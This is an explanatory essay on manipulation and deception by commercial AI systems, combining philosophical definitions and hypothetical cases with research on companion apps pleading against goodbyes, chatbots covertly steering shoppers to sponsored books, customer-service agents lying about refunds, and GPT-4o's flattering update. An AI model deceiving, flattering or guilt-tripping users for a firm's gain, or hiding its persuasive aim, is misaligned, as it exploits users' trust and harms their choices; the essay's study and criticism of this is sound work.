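# Manipulation and Deception by Commercial AI Systems: Intent, Consumer Fraud and Betrayal of Trust

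## The parties, the terms and four example cases

Manipulation and deception by commercial AI systems are forms of wrongful influence. They arise when a company trains or deploys an AI system to talk with customers, and the system's messages mislead them or play on their feelings, usually to the company's advantage. These systems include shopping assistants, customer service chatbots, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant. Most run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it.

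*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. It adds that usage keeps outpacing revenue, which makes advertising inside the conversation attractive to AI companies. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 percent had used an AI companion and one in three said they had chosen one over a real person for a serious conversation.

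When people judge a lie or a guilt trip, they usually assume that one person is influencing another. A man who sells a friend a car he knows is faulty chooses the words, knows the truth, wants the money and receives it. When a company's chatbot misleads a customer, those four things may not all be true of one party. The system produces the words, the company gets the money, and there may be no person who knew of the false sentence before the customer read it.

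### The user, the system and the firm

Every conversation with a commercial AI system involves a user, the AI system and a firm, which here means the company that trains the system, deploys it or sets its goals. Sometimes two companies share the firm's role. A developer trains the model, and a deployer, such as an online shop, offers it to customers under its own brand. A second paper, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026), proposes that each company's duties should then depend on what it controls. Whoever sets the training goals should answer for those goals, and whoever monitors and revises the deployed system should answer for that work.

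In the paper on companions, Lange's argument depends on the "constitutive control" that companies keep over the products they make. The firm determines how the system responds through its training data, instructions, memory and persona. It can change those responses at any time, without the system's consent or resistance, and it can end the character. Outsiders to a human friendship sometimes have a little of this power. An employer shapes how a person behaves at work, and a therapist may change how that person sees her friends, but neither can rewrite her personality overnight, and she can resist both.

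A sale by a human shop assistant also involves three parties: the employer, the assistant and the customer. The employer can pay the assistant a commission for pushing one brand, but she still has her own opinion of the goods and can refuse to lie, quietly warn a customer or resign. A language model may also decline an instruction, but only as far as its training has disposed it to, and the company that trains it can remove that disposition.

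Users can only adjust settings, hold back information or leave. They cannot inspect the training data, the firm's tests or its plans for the next update, so they cannot check whose interests an answer serves. Lange contrasts the firm with a doctor or a teacher, who also exercises judgement over things that matter to someone else but cannot set and revise the terms of the relationship alone. On an ordinary search page, a shopper can scroll past advertisements or block them, but in a chat, as Salvi and colleagues observe, the model that answers the question also picks and describes the products.

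However, the firm usually controls only the range of things its system may produce, not each particular sentence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system could learn manipulative behaviour that its designers never intended, either by imitating human writing that contains it or because training rewarded whatever won users' clicks and approval. A firm can therefore have more power over its system than any employer has over a shop assistant, yet know less about what the system is telling customers.

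### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and fraud

An example helps distinguish the main terms. Ana wants to cancel her gym membership, and Ben, who works at the front desk, wants her to stay.

Persuasion here means influencing someone by offering reasons she can weigh for herself. Ben truthfully tells Ana that her annual plan costs less per visit than the pay-as-you-go rate. She may still leave, but if she stays, it is because of a fact about the price.

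Manipulation influences a person in a way that fails to respect their own reasoning. For example, Ben tells Ana that after all the effort he has put into her training, he can't believe she would do this to him. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes guilt trips like this one in a list of ten familiar tactics, alongside nagging, charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. However, making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation. Philosophers disagree about where the failure of respect lies, and variously describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

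Deception means causing a false belief. For example, Ben tells Ana that the swimming pool will reopen on Monday, when he knows that it has closed for good. He could also mislead her without saying anything false. If builders are turning the pool into a weights room, he can tell her that the builders are in this week and let her conclude that the pool will reopen. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts both silence and true statements that imply a falsehood as means of deceiving.

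Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. In an example from the same entry, Steffi mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday, tells Paul so, and he believes her. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived Paul. Many others reserve the word for causing a false belief on purpose, and would say she has only misled him. Ethicists usually use the narrower sense, while consumer law often treats a statement as deceptive regardless of the speaker's intent. A chatbot's mistake can therefore be deceptive under consumer law but not in the narrower sense.

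Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. For example, Ben tells Ana that he will post her medical form online if she cancels. Ana may be reasoning well when she gives in, because the threat works by making the consequences of leaving worse. The philosopher Robert Nozick's influential 1969 analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* presents it, requires among other things that the threat be credible to the person who receives it. The Stanford entry uses the word in a narrow sense that excludes emotional manipulation and mere disapproval, so Ben's guilt trip does not count as coercion.

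Fraud, which lawyers also call deceit, is a legal wrong and much narrower than deception. The classic statement comes from the House of Lords in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power. It also needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which refused it for most of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors. He lost because they had honestly believed the statement. The judges held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter. Carelessness can be evidence of it but is not enough alone. The speaker must also intend someone to act on the statement, and that person must act on it and suffer a loss,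 as the Welsh Government's definition states. Ben therefore commits fraud if he tells the lie about the pool to make Ana renew, and she pays for another year because of it.

Several bodies of law are relevant to this kind of conduct. Consumer protection law aims to stop traders from misleading buyers or treating them unfairly. Most American rules against deceptive trade practices do not require proof of intent, but Carroll and colleagues note that courts still treat such proof as key evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* explains that tort law allows the victim of a legal wrong, such as defamation or negligence, to sue the wrongdoer, usually for damages. Fiduciary law requires people such as trustees, who exercise judgement over the important interests of someone who cannot adequately protect herself, to put those interests before their own.

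### Four example cases

The following cases are hypothetical and leave out the complications of real disputes. Three have close counterparts in research or recent events.

In the goodbye case, a woman has been chatting for some weeks with a character in a companion app. One evening she types "goodnight", and the character pleads with her to stay a little longer, saying it will be lonely without her. She stays for another twenty minutes. The firm earns more from longer sessions and has trained the system to produce them, but no employee wrote the plea.

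Replies of this kind are common in real products. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six widely used companion apps. The researchers had another AI model play a user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the app's answer. Two coders agreed that 374 of 1,000 answers from five of the apps were emotionally manipulative, such as "You're leaving already?" or "I exist solely for you, remember?" The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, gave 200 answers, none of them manipulative, so a companion app can evidently do without such pleas. The audit did not establish whether anyone at the other five firms asked for the manipulative replies.

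Some answers went further and described the character grabbing the user by the arm. De Freitas and colleagues class these as "physical or coercive restraint". They are hardly coercion on the narrow definition, since a text character cannot hold anyone and the user can close the app.

In the sponsored book case, a reader asks an AI assistant to suggest a novel for a long flight. The assistant recommends one whose publisher has paid the firm to promote it, but does not mention the payment. It describes the book accurately, and the reader buys it. If this is deception, it is deception by omission, because the reader assumes the advice is impartial and the assistant does not correct her.

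Salvi and colleagues tested a closely similar case in an experiment with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose one book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. Among people who used a search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent picked one, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored titles without labelling them, 61.2 percent picked one, and fewer than a quarter of that group reported noticing any bias. Yet when offered a dollar instead of their book, the people the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often as everyone else, so the results show the chatbot's influence much more clearly than any loss to the reader.

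In the false refund case, a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether she can return headphones after opening the box. The chatbot mistakenly replies that the shop refunds opened items within thirty days. The shop has no such policy. She buys the headphones, dislikes them and asks for her money back, but the shop refuses. Nobody at the shop wrote the chatbot's statement or knew about it, and an outside developer supplied the model. The directors in *Derry v Peek* escaped liability because they believed what they had published. In the refund case, it is unclear whether anyone had any belief about the chatbot's statement.

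In the changed companion case, a man has talked every day for a year with a character in a companion app and thinks of it as a close friend. Overnight, the firm changes the character's personality or withdraws the character. The terms of service allow both, and the case may involve no false statement. The man is distressed, and nobody in the conversation can explain or reverse the decision.

Real firms have made such changes for different reasons. Lange describes how Luka, the company behind Replika, removed sexually explicit roleplay from the app in February 2023, after which users found their companions "cold" and "distant". Character.AI tightened its content filters in 2023 and 2024, and characters that people had known for months became evasive. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT much more flattering, and the company reversed it within days. A stricter filter may protect some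 users and a reversal may correct an error, so the firm in the changed companion case need not have acted from greed.

These cases raise two questions. The first is whose intent counts, if anyone's. In the sponsored book case, people at the firm decided to take the publisher's money and not disclose it. In the goodbye case, somebody chose longer sessions as a goal, but nobody chose the plea. In the false refund case, it is hard to find any person who wanted the customer to believe the false statement. The system itself may be able to intend things in some useful sense, or intent may be the wrong thing to look for.

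The other question is whether the wrong is a bad transaction or a betrayal of trust. The customer with the headphones can say how much money she lost. The reader may enjoy her novel, the woman who said goodnight lost twenty minutes, and the man with the altered companion received everything the firm promised in its terms of service. Perhaps these three suffered ordinary consumer losses that are hard to price. Or the wrong may lie in how the firm treated people who had come to trust its product, and would remain even if nobody had lost anything.

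## How commercial goals shape what an AI system says, and what users then do

In the goodbye case, the firm wants longer sessions and the character pleads with the user to stay, but no employee wrote the plea. A commercial goal can lead to a manipulative message in three main ways. The firm can instruct the system to influence users, it can train the system with rewards that happen to favour manipulative replies, or the system can imitate manipulative language from the human writing it learned from. These often combine, and an observer can rarely tell from the message alone which one produced it. The difference matters because an instruction is much better evidence of what a firm intended than a side effect of training is.

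### Instructions, rewards and imitation

Companies usually instruct a language model through a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the conversation and the customer never sees. The prompt can order the model to mislead people, or it can merely state a business goal. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares the two. Its test, KnownLieBench, puts a model in the role of a customer service agent in eight fields, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. The results include only cases in which the written rules favour the customer and the company would prefer a different outcome.

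Before each conversation, the researchers ask the same model a neutral question to check that it can correctly state what the customer is owed, because language models also produce falsehoods by mistake, which researchers call hallucination. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses "lying" only for falsehoods that a model produces to serve another goal even though it has the correct answer, as when a chatbot with a sales target hides a product's faults.

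In the refund cases, the prompt with only a business goal tells the agent that cash refunds count against its record and that it should avoid them "by any means available", but does not mention lying. The prompt that explicitly orders deception tells the agent to say that a refund to the customer's card is impossible and to give a plausible reason. Across eighteen models, the agents made false claims in about 25 percent of cases with the business-goal prompt and about 69 percent with the explicit order to deceive. When the prompt simply asked for an accurate answer, the rate was 2.1 percent or less for every model with a reported figure.

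The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5.5 made no false claims under either prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash made few when given only the goal and many when told to deceive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of cases with the goal alone. A firm may therefore get false claims without asking for them, depending on which model it buys and how strongly it words the goal. The customers in these tests were also AI models, so the results do not measure how many real customers would believe the false claims.

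In the reward route, the developer has the system produce many replies during training and scores them against an optimisation objective, such as sales, session length or user ratings. It then adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The developer doesn't have to describe a good reply in advance. If pleading keeps people in the conversation, and the score is based on session length, the model will plead more often even if the developer never thought of pleading.

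A language model can produce manipulative language by imitation, even if no one tells it to manipulate users or rewards it for commercial results. The human writing it learns from includes sales patter, guilt trips and romantic melodrama. If a firm gives the model the role of a devoted partner, it may produce what devoted partners in fiction say when someone leaves.

Commercial goals may have led AI models to mislead each other in a bargaining experiment. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five commercially or openly available models haggle over groceries, with one copy of a model as buyer and another as seller. The prompts did not ask for dishonesty, but agents with private information regularly misled the other side about the price they would accept. One seller whose true minimum was $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. The models may have learned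 this from people, who haggle the same way. However, the experiment cannot separate imitation from the effects of the models' further training or the financial interest the prompts gave each agent.

The false refund case probably has a related origin. Huan and colleagues attribute hallucination to the way models learn to produce likely text. Many shops refund opened items within thirty days, so a sentence announcing that policy is likely text even for a shop that doesn't have it, and a model could produce it without being given a sales target.

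### Training a model to sell

The reward route is the hardest of the three to observe from outside a company because firms seldom publish their training objectives. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) reproduced it on a small scale with two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with leading commercial systems.

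The researchers gave each model 1,024 descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon. They told it to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". For each product, the model wrote two one-paragraph sales pitches, with some reasoning before each. A different model, GPT-4o mini, then played twenty customers, each with a short biography. Each customer read both pitches, commented on them and chose one.

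El and Zou kept the pitch that most customers preferred, discarded the other and trained the model on the winner. In this method, which they call rejection fine-tuning, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over all products:

−log π(m | a)

Here *a* is the product description, *m* is the winning pitch together with the reasoning before it, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model would write *m* when given *a*. Making the quantity smaller makes the winning text more probable. The formula has no term for truth, so if an invented detail helps a pitch win, training reinforces that detail along with the rest of the text.

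The researchers tried a second method, text feedback, which also trains the model to predict the twenty customers' comments. The comments give the model information about why a pitch appealed to them, not only that it won.

El and Zou had the trained models write pitches for 1,024 new products. Simulated customers compared these with pitches from the untrained models, and GPT-4o flagged pitches that seemed deceptive or unfair. One product was a Garmin watch case. The untrained model did not mention its material. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning praised its "high-quality materials", and the model trained with text feedback described soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

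The abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The first is Llama's gain from rejection fine-tuning, and the second is the rise in its flagged pitches after text feedback. The "increase in sales" is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50 percent when customers chose between its pitches and the untrained model's. The table matches each gain with the misrepresentation rate for the same model and method.

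| Model and training method | Win rate against untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 14 percent rise for Llama is thus an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more flagged pitches in a thousand. Even this small increase is uncertain, because El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and all of the increase comes from one run. In each of the other two, the rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training. Qwen's rate rose by more, but its pitches won hardly any more customers than before, so these rows do not show that dishonesty increased a model's sales.

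El and Zou got better evidence when they repeated the experiment with simulated customers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama trained with text feedback won 57.09 percent of comparisons, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent. Every run of the check on the trained model gave a higher rate than any run on the untrained one. Qwen with the same training won 57.75 percent, while its misrepresentation rate stayed at about 1.2 percent. Training for sales can evidently make a model more deceptive, but a model can also learn to sell better without much change in its honesty.

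El and Zou then tested whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. Thirty-eight participants read pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training on text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. This suggests that a firm can use simulated customers to make its advertising more persuasive to humans, but the experiment did not establish that false details caused the preference. Participants also made no actual purchases, and El and Zou note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

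### Does rewarding profit make a system less honest?

KnownLieBench trained the same Llama model on customer service conversations and got a different result. In online training, the model held complete conversations and earned a reward when the company got the outcome it preferred, such as paying store credit instead of cash. After fifty training steps, the share of cases with a false claim had gone from 51 to 53 percent. The 95 percent interval for the change ran from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10, so there was no clear effect. KnownLieBench also tried rewarding the lies themselves, using another AI model to identify them. The rate rose from 47 to 52 percent with one training method and to 55 percent with another, but the intervals for both changes included zero.

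Training in the other direction did reduce false claims. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations in which the customer received what the rules required, the rate fell from 51 to 40 percent. A firm may therefore be able to reduce false claims by changing which outcomes it rewards, although this worked clearly with only one of the methods the researchers tested.

The null result does not refute El and Zou. An experiment with a margin of eight points in either direction could not detect a rise of one point, let alone a third of a point. The models also behaved very differently before training. Llama misrepresented products in about 2 percent of pitches when prompted to stay true to the description, and made false claims in about half of cases when prompted to protect the company's money. The two studies counted different things, but the contrast suggests that the wording of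 a prompt can matter far more than a short round of training. The model also had little to learn from, because the company got its preferred outcome in only about 10 percent of the untrained model's conversations. The researchers warn that longer or different training might still increase deception.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to haggle. In their game, the seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and the trained agent is rewarded for the share of the gap it captures. Another model rated how honestly each agent spoke about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness even against its own interest. Training lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points and the seller's by as much as 0.72. With one training method, the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit,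 so the untrained buyer lost money. Training also lowered honesty in tests with more expensive goods and in ratings by a second model.

The reward in that experiment did not mention deception, so it is a clean example of the reward route. But bargaining may be an unusually easy place to learn dishonesty, because a bluff about one's limit can directly improve the price. People also half expect such bluffs from a seller, but not from a help desk. Together, the three studies make it likely that rewarding profit can erode honesty in small models, but they do not reliably show how much, and none tested the training of a large commercial assistant.

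The clearest real instance of the reward route is an update that made GPT-4o, the model then running ChatGPT, flatter users. The reward involved ratings rather than sales. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025. It said it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research that links flattery in chatbots to training on consumers' preferences.

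This can happen without any manager wanting the system to flatter users. OpenAI chose to reward approval, which is a reasonable proxy for a good answer, but flattery also earns approval. This explanation comes from the company itself, and outsiders cannot rerun the training without the added reward to see how much of the flattery would remain. Still, the process it describes, in a product with hundreds of millions of users, is the same one that El and Zou set up deliberately. After the withdrawal, OpenAI could no longer claim not to know that ratings can produce flattery, and it had reason to expect this to happen again.

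### What shoppers do when a chatbot promotes products

In an e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2 percent of people chose a sponsored book when using a chatbot instructed to promote them, compared with 22.4 percent when using a search page. To test whether the chat format explained the difference, the researchers gave a third group a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In that group, 26.8 percent chose a sponsored book, which is not a statistically significant increase over the search page. The instruction to persuade therefore accounts for most of the effect. It worked about equally well with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

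The researchers told the models to persuade, and the models varied their techniques between conversations. Almost every sponsored book got superlatives and emotional language, and hardly any of the others did. The models also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often. They rarely made things up outright, but did so in about 3 percentage points more of their descriptions of sponsored books than of other books.

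The chatbots did much of their steering through what they wrote about the unsponsored books. They attached caveats and warnings to these titles 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 percentage points more often. Readers were also more likely to pick a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots used these tactics more. This correlation doesn't show that the tactics caused the choice, because the models adapted to each reader, and readers who were easy to persuade may have prompted more persuasion. But the finding complicates the sponsored book case, where the assistant describes the promoted novel accurately, because an assistant could say only true things about that novel and still mislead the reader by describing its rivals unfairly.

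In a second study, Salvi and colleagues tried disclosure as a remedy. They warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted product. 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than in the unlabelled version. That drop was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a real reduction of around twelve points. The comparison is slightly weaker because the researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks later with newly recruited participants. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a label alone protects buyers, which matters for the disclosure duties in consumer law.

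The labels may have failed because they identified the sponsored product but didn't explain the chatbot's behaviour. A reader could see that a book was sponsored and still take the chatbot's warning about a competing book as honest advice. Salvi and colleagues compared the conversations and found that the label hardly changed the models' arguments. Occasionally a model presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

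In the last version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasive purpose. The share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7 percent, still nearly twice the rate for the search page. To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the chatbot had favoured. Each person's score was the proportion of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average was 9.5 percent with concealment, 17.9 percent without it and 35.1 percent with labels. A firm that gave such an instruction would lose about half of the chatbot's extra influence compared with a search page, but few customers would realise what had happened.

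Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Because most people who had kept their book still wanted it, the researchers infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. This inference seems too strong, since more than 60 percent of each group had preferred a dollar to a book that cost at least $2.99 even before the reveal, so few participants can have been very attached to their choice.

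The study covers one shopping session and one type of cheap product, and the participants were not spending their own money. It does not show that anyone regretted the book a month later, or that a chatbot could steer people equally well towards a loan or an insurance policy. The effect could be smaller where buyers have more to lose. It could also be larger, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would match them to the reader.

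### What users do when a companion resists a goodbye

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which people do not normally do with a website. In conversation records from three chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations, and in more than half among some of the longest ones. A farewell is a signal the app can use to detect that the user is about to leave. Most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so the companies that run them have a financial reason to delay the user's departure.

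In the audit of companion apps, 37.4 percent of replies to farewells were manipulative, but that figure excludes the app Flourish. The rate over all 1,200 farewells is about 31 percent. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although an AI model played the user. De Freitas's announcement for a talk in April 2026 still put the rate at over a third.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 American adults, part of a series with about 3,300 participants. Each person talked for fifteen minutes with Jessie, an AI companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then had to choose and send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of the tactics, after which the person could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table gives each tactic's share of the manipulative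 replies in the audit, and the average number of messages and seconds that followed Jessie's answer in the experiment.

| Jessie's answer | What it does | Share in audit | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the character | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
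| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user has yet to hear | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | Describes the character holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues as if the user had not spoken | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some replies evidently fell under two tactics.)

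According to the abstract, manipulative farewells raised engagement "by up to 14×". Only the number of messages rose by close to that much, and only with farewells that played on fear of missing out, which raised the average from 0.23 to 3.60. The same tactic raised time spent about sixfold, from 16 to 98 seconds, and words written sevenfold. The other tactics added between 26 and 47 seconds. All of the increases were statistically significant, but even fourteen times the 16 seconds that people stayed after an ordinary goodbye would be less than four minutes.

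In the most effective message, Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing before the user left. Asking what it was would be a natural reply to anyone who said this, whereas the friendly goodbye left nothing to answer. The experiment did not test a harmless open question for comparison, such as whether the user would like a reminder for tomorrow, so some of the fourteenfold difference may come from leaving the conversation open rather than from playing on users' feelings.

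De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt on reading Jessie's answer, and tested which feelings accounted for the extra messages. Anger helped to explain the extra messages under every tactic, and curiosity helped to explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out tactic. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain any of the extra messages. The result for guilt is not very surprising, since participants had known Jessie for only a quarter of an hour. The woman in the goodbye case has talked with her character for weeks and could react differently.

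The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative answer. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. More than 40 percent of people answered politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. A measure of engagement based on messages or minutes would count all these replies as success, even those from people repeating that they wanted to leave. A firm that trained its system on such a measure would reward manipulative answers whether or not users welcomed them.

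It is unclear whether the commercial apps came to produce their replies that way. The manipulative answers appeared after only four exchanges, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign that they are part of the apps' default behaviour. That behaviour could come from instructions, rewards or imitation. On Character.ai, users also create many of the characters themselves, and a user who writes a jealous boyfriend may get jealous farewells even if the firm did nothing to encourage them. Flourish focuses on wellness, is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. The audit cannot establish which of these differences from the other apps explains its clean record.

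The tactics may also be bad for business. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the messages that prolonged conversations also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to leave the app and speak badly of it, and more likely to think the company legally liable. Needy and coercive language had the worst effect. A firm that tracked only session length would see the longer conversations immediately but miss any customers it lost later. However, participants reported these intentions after a short encounter, and someone who is attached to a companion may find it harder to leave than a paid participant expects.

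Neither this research nor the book study followed people over time. De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed and how many messages they sent after a single goodbye. They did not test whether months of such replies make users lonelier, more dependent or poorer. They showed that a well-timed sentence can keep people chatting after they have said they want to leave, usually for less than two minutes.

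## What makes influence manipulative or deceptive

A reply that makes someone feel guilty for saying goodbye can keep them talking, but so can a reminder about an early train, which nobody would call manipulative. So a message isn't manipulative just because it works, and philosophers disagree about what does make it manipulative. If manipulation is influence that people fail to notice, a firm may be able to fix it with a label, but a label will do little if manipulation is a kind of pressure.

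### Hidden influence

On one popular account, manipulation works by staying hidden. This view's best-known defenders are Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

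This account works well for framing effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent of people survive it than when told that 10 percent die. A clinic could have its chatbot always quote the survival rate, and few patients would notice that the wording had influenced them. The account also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, because someone who hears an argument or a threat knows how the speaker is trying to influence her.

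The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) rejects the account in *(Online) manipulation*, using an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know exactly what her father is doing, yet he still seems to be manipulating her.

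Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman has not manipulated this buyer, but would have manipulated a less alert one. Susser and colleagues can answer that he tried and failed, but that answer does not help with Janice's father, who hides nothing. Klenk also worries that governments which accept this account will teach the public to spot tricks rather than stop companies from using them, because teaching is politically easier.

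### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The standard example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who plants a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, which gives him a false belief and an unwarranted rage. On this account, deception is one of several kinds of trickery, and many guilt trips count as manipulation even when they are open, because the guilt is excessive.

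Philosophers who accept the trickery account disagree about whose ideals matter. In Noggle's original version, the influencer's own ideals matter, so Janice's father is not manipulating her, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. Others, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether guilt really is inappropriate, whatever the father thinks. This disagreement matters for AI because a chatbot may have no opinion about when guilt is appropriate.

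The hardest cases for the trickery account involve pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If Mark means it, he still seems to be manipulating her, even though she has no false belief and her alarm is appropriate.

Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it but takes it to keep the doctor's goodwill. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

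Not all manipulation involves pressure. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, and most proponents of the pressure account claim only that some manipulation works through pressure. Pressure can also be non-manipulative, as when an employee truthfully tells her boss that she will leave without a pay rise. She is pressuring him but hardly manipulating him. Joel Rudinow's 1978 analysis deals with such cases by counting pressure as manipulative only when it targets a supposed weakness that will make the person unable to resist.

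Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but does not explain what the two have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. The patient makes the second kind of mistake if she thinks she should refuse the drug but takes it anyway. Carola may not be making that mistake, because she can reasonably decide that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband.

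### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's 2021 definition, a person acts manipulatively if he aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. Iago uses the handkerchief because it will work, and he doesn't care whether it helps Othello see his situation accurately. Klenk first called this carelessness, but later preferred "indifference" because a skilled manipulator may plan with great care.

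Even sound arguments can be manipulative on this account. Klenk imagines a politician who does not care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. Her voters have made no mistake, so the trickery account does not easily explain what is wrong. Klenk's explanation is that she chose good arguments only because they were effective.

The account is attractive for AI because it does not require anyone to intend a trick. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk discusses A/B testing, in which software shows visitors different versions of a web page and can automatically adopt the more successful one. The winning page might make a subscription very hard to cancel. The company's staff may have wanted only an effective page, but nothing in the process favoured pages that helped customers decide well. Klenk allows a goal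 to be a function, such as the function of a video site's "watch next" button to keep people watching. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he adds that a design can have such a function even if no person or group intended the result.

It may seem odd to call software indifferent to people's reasons, since a stone is indifferent to them too. Klenk once argued that technology is manipulative by nature because it cannot care about reasons. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), he writes that he is no longer sure, and that this inability may instead mean technology is not the kind of thing that can be either manipulative or non-manipulative. The functional version partly avoids this problem because it depends on how a firm or a training process selected a message, which investigators can study without deciding whether the system cares about anything.

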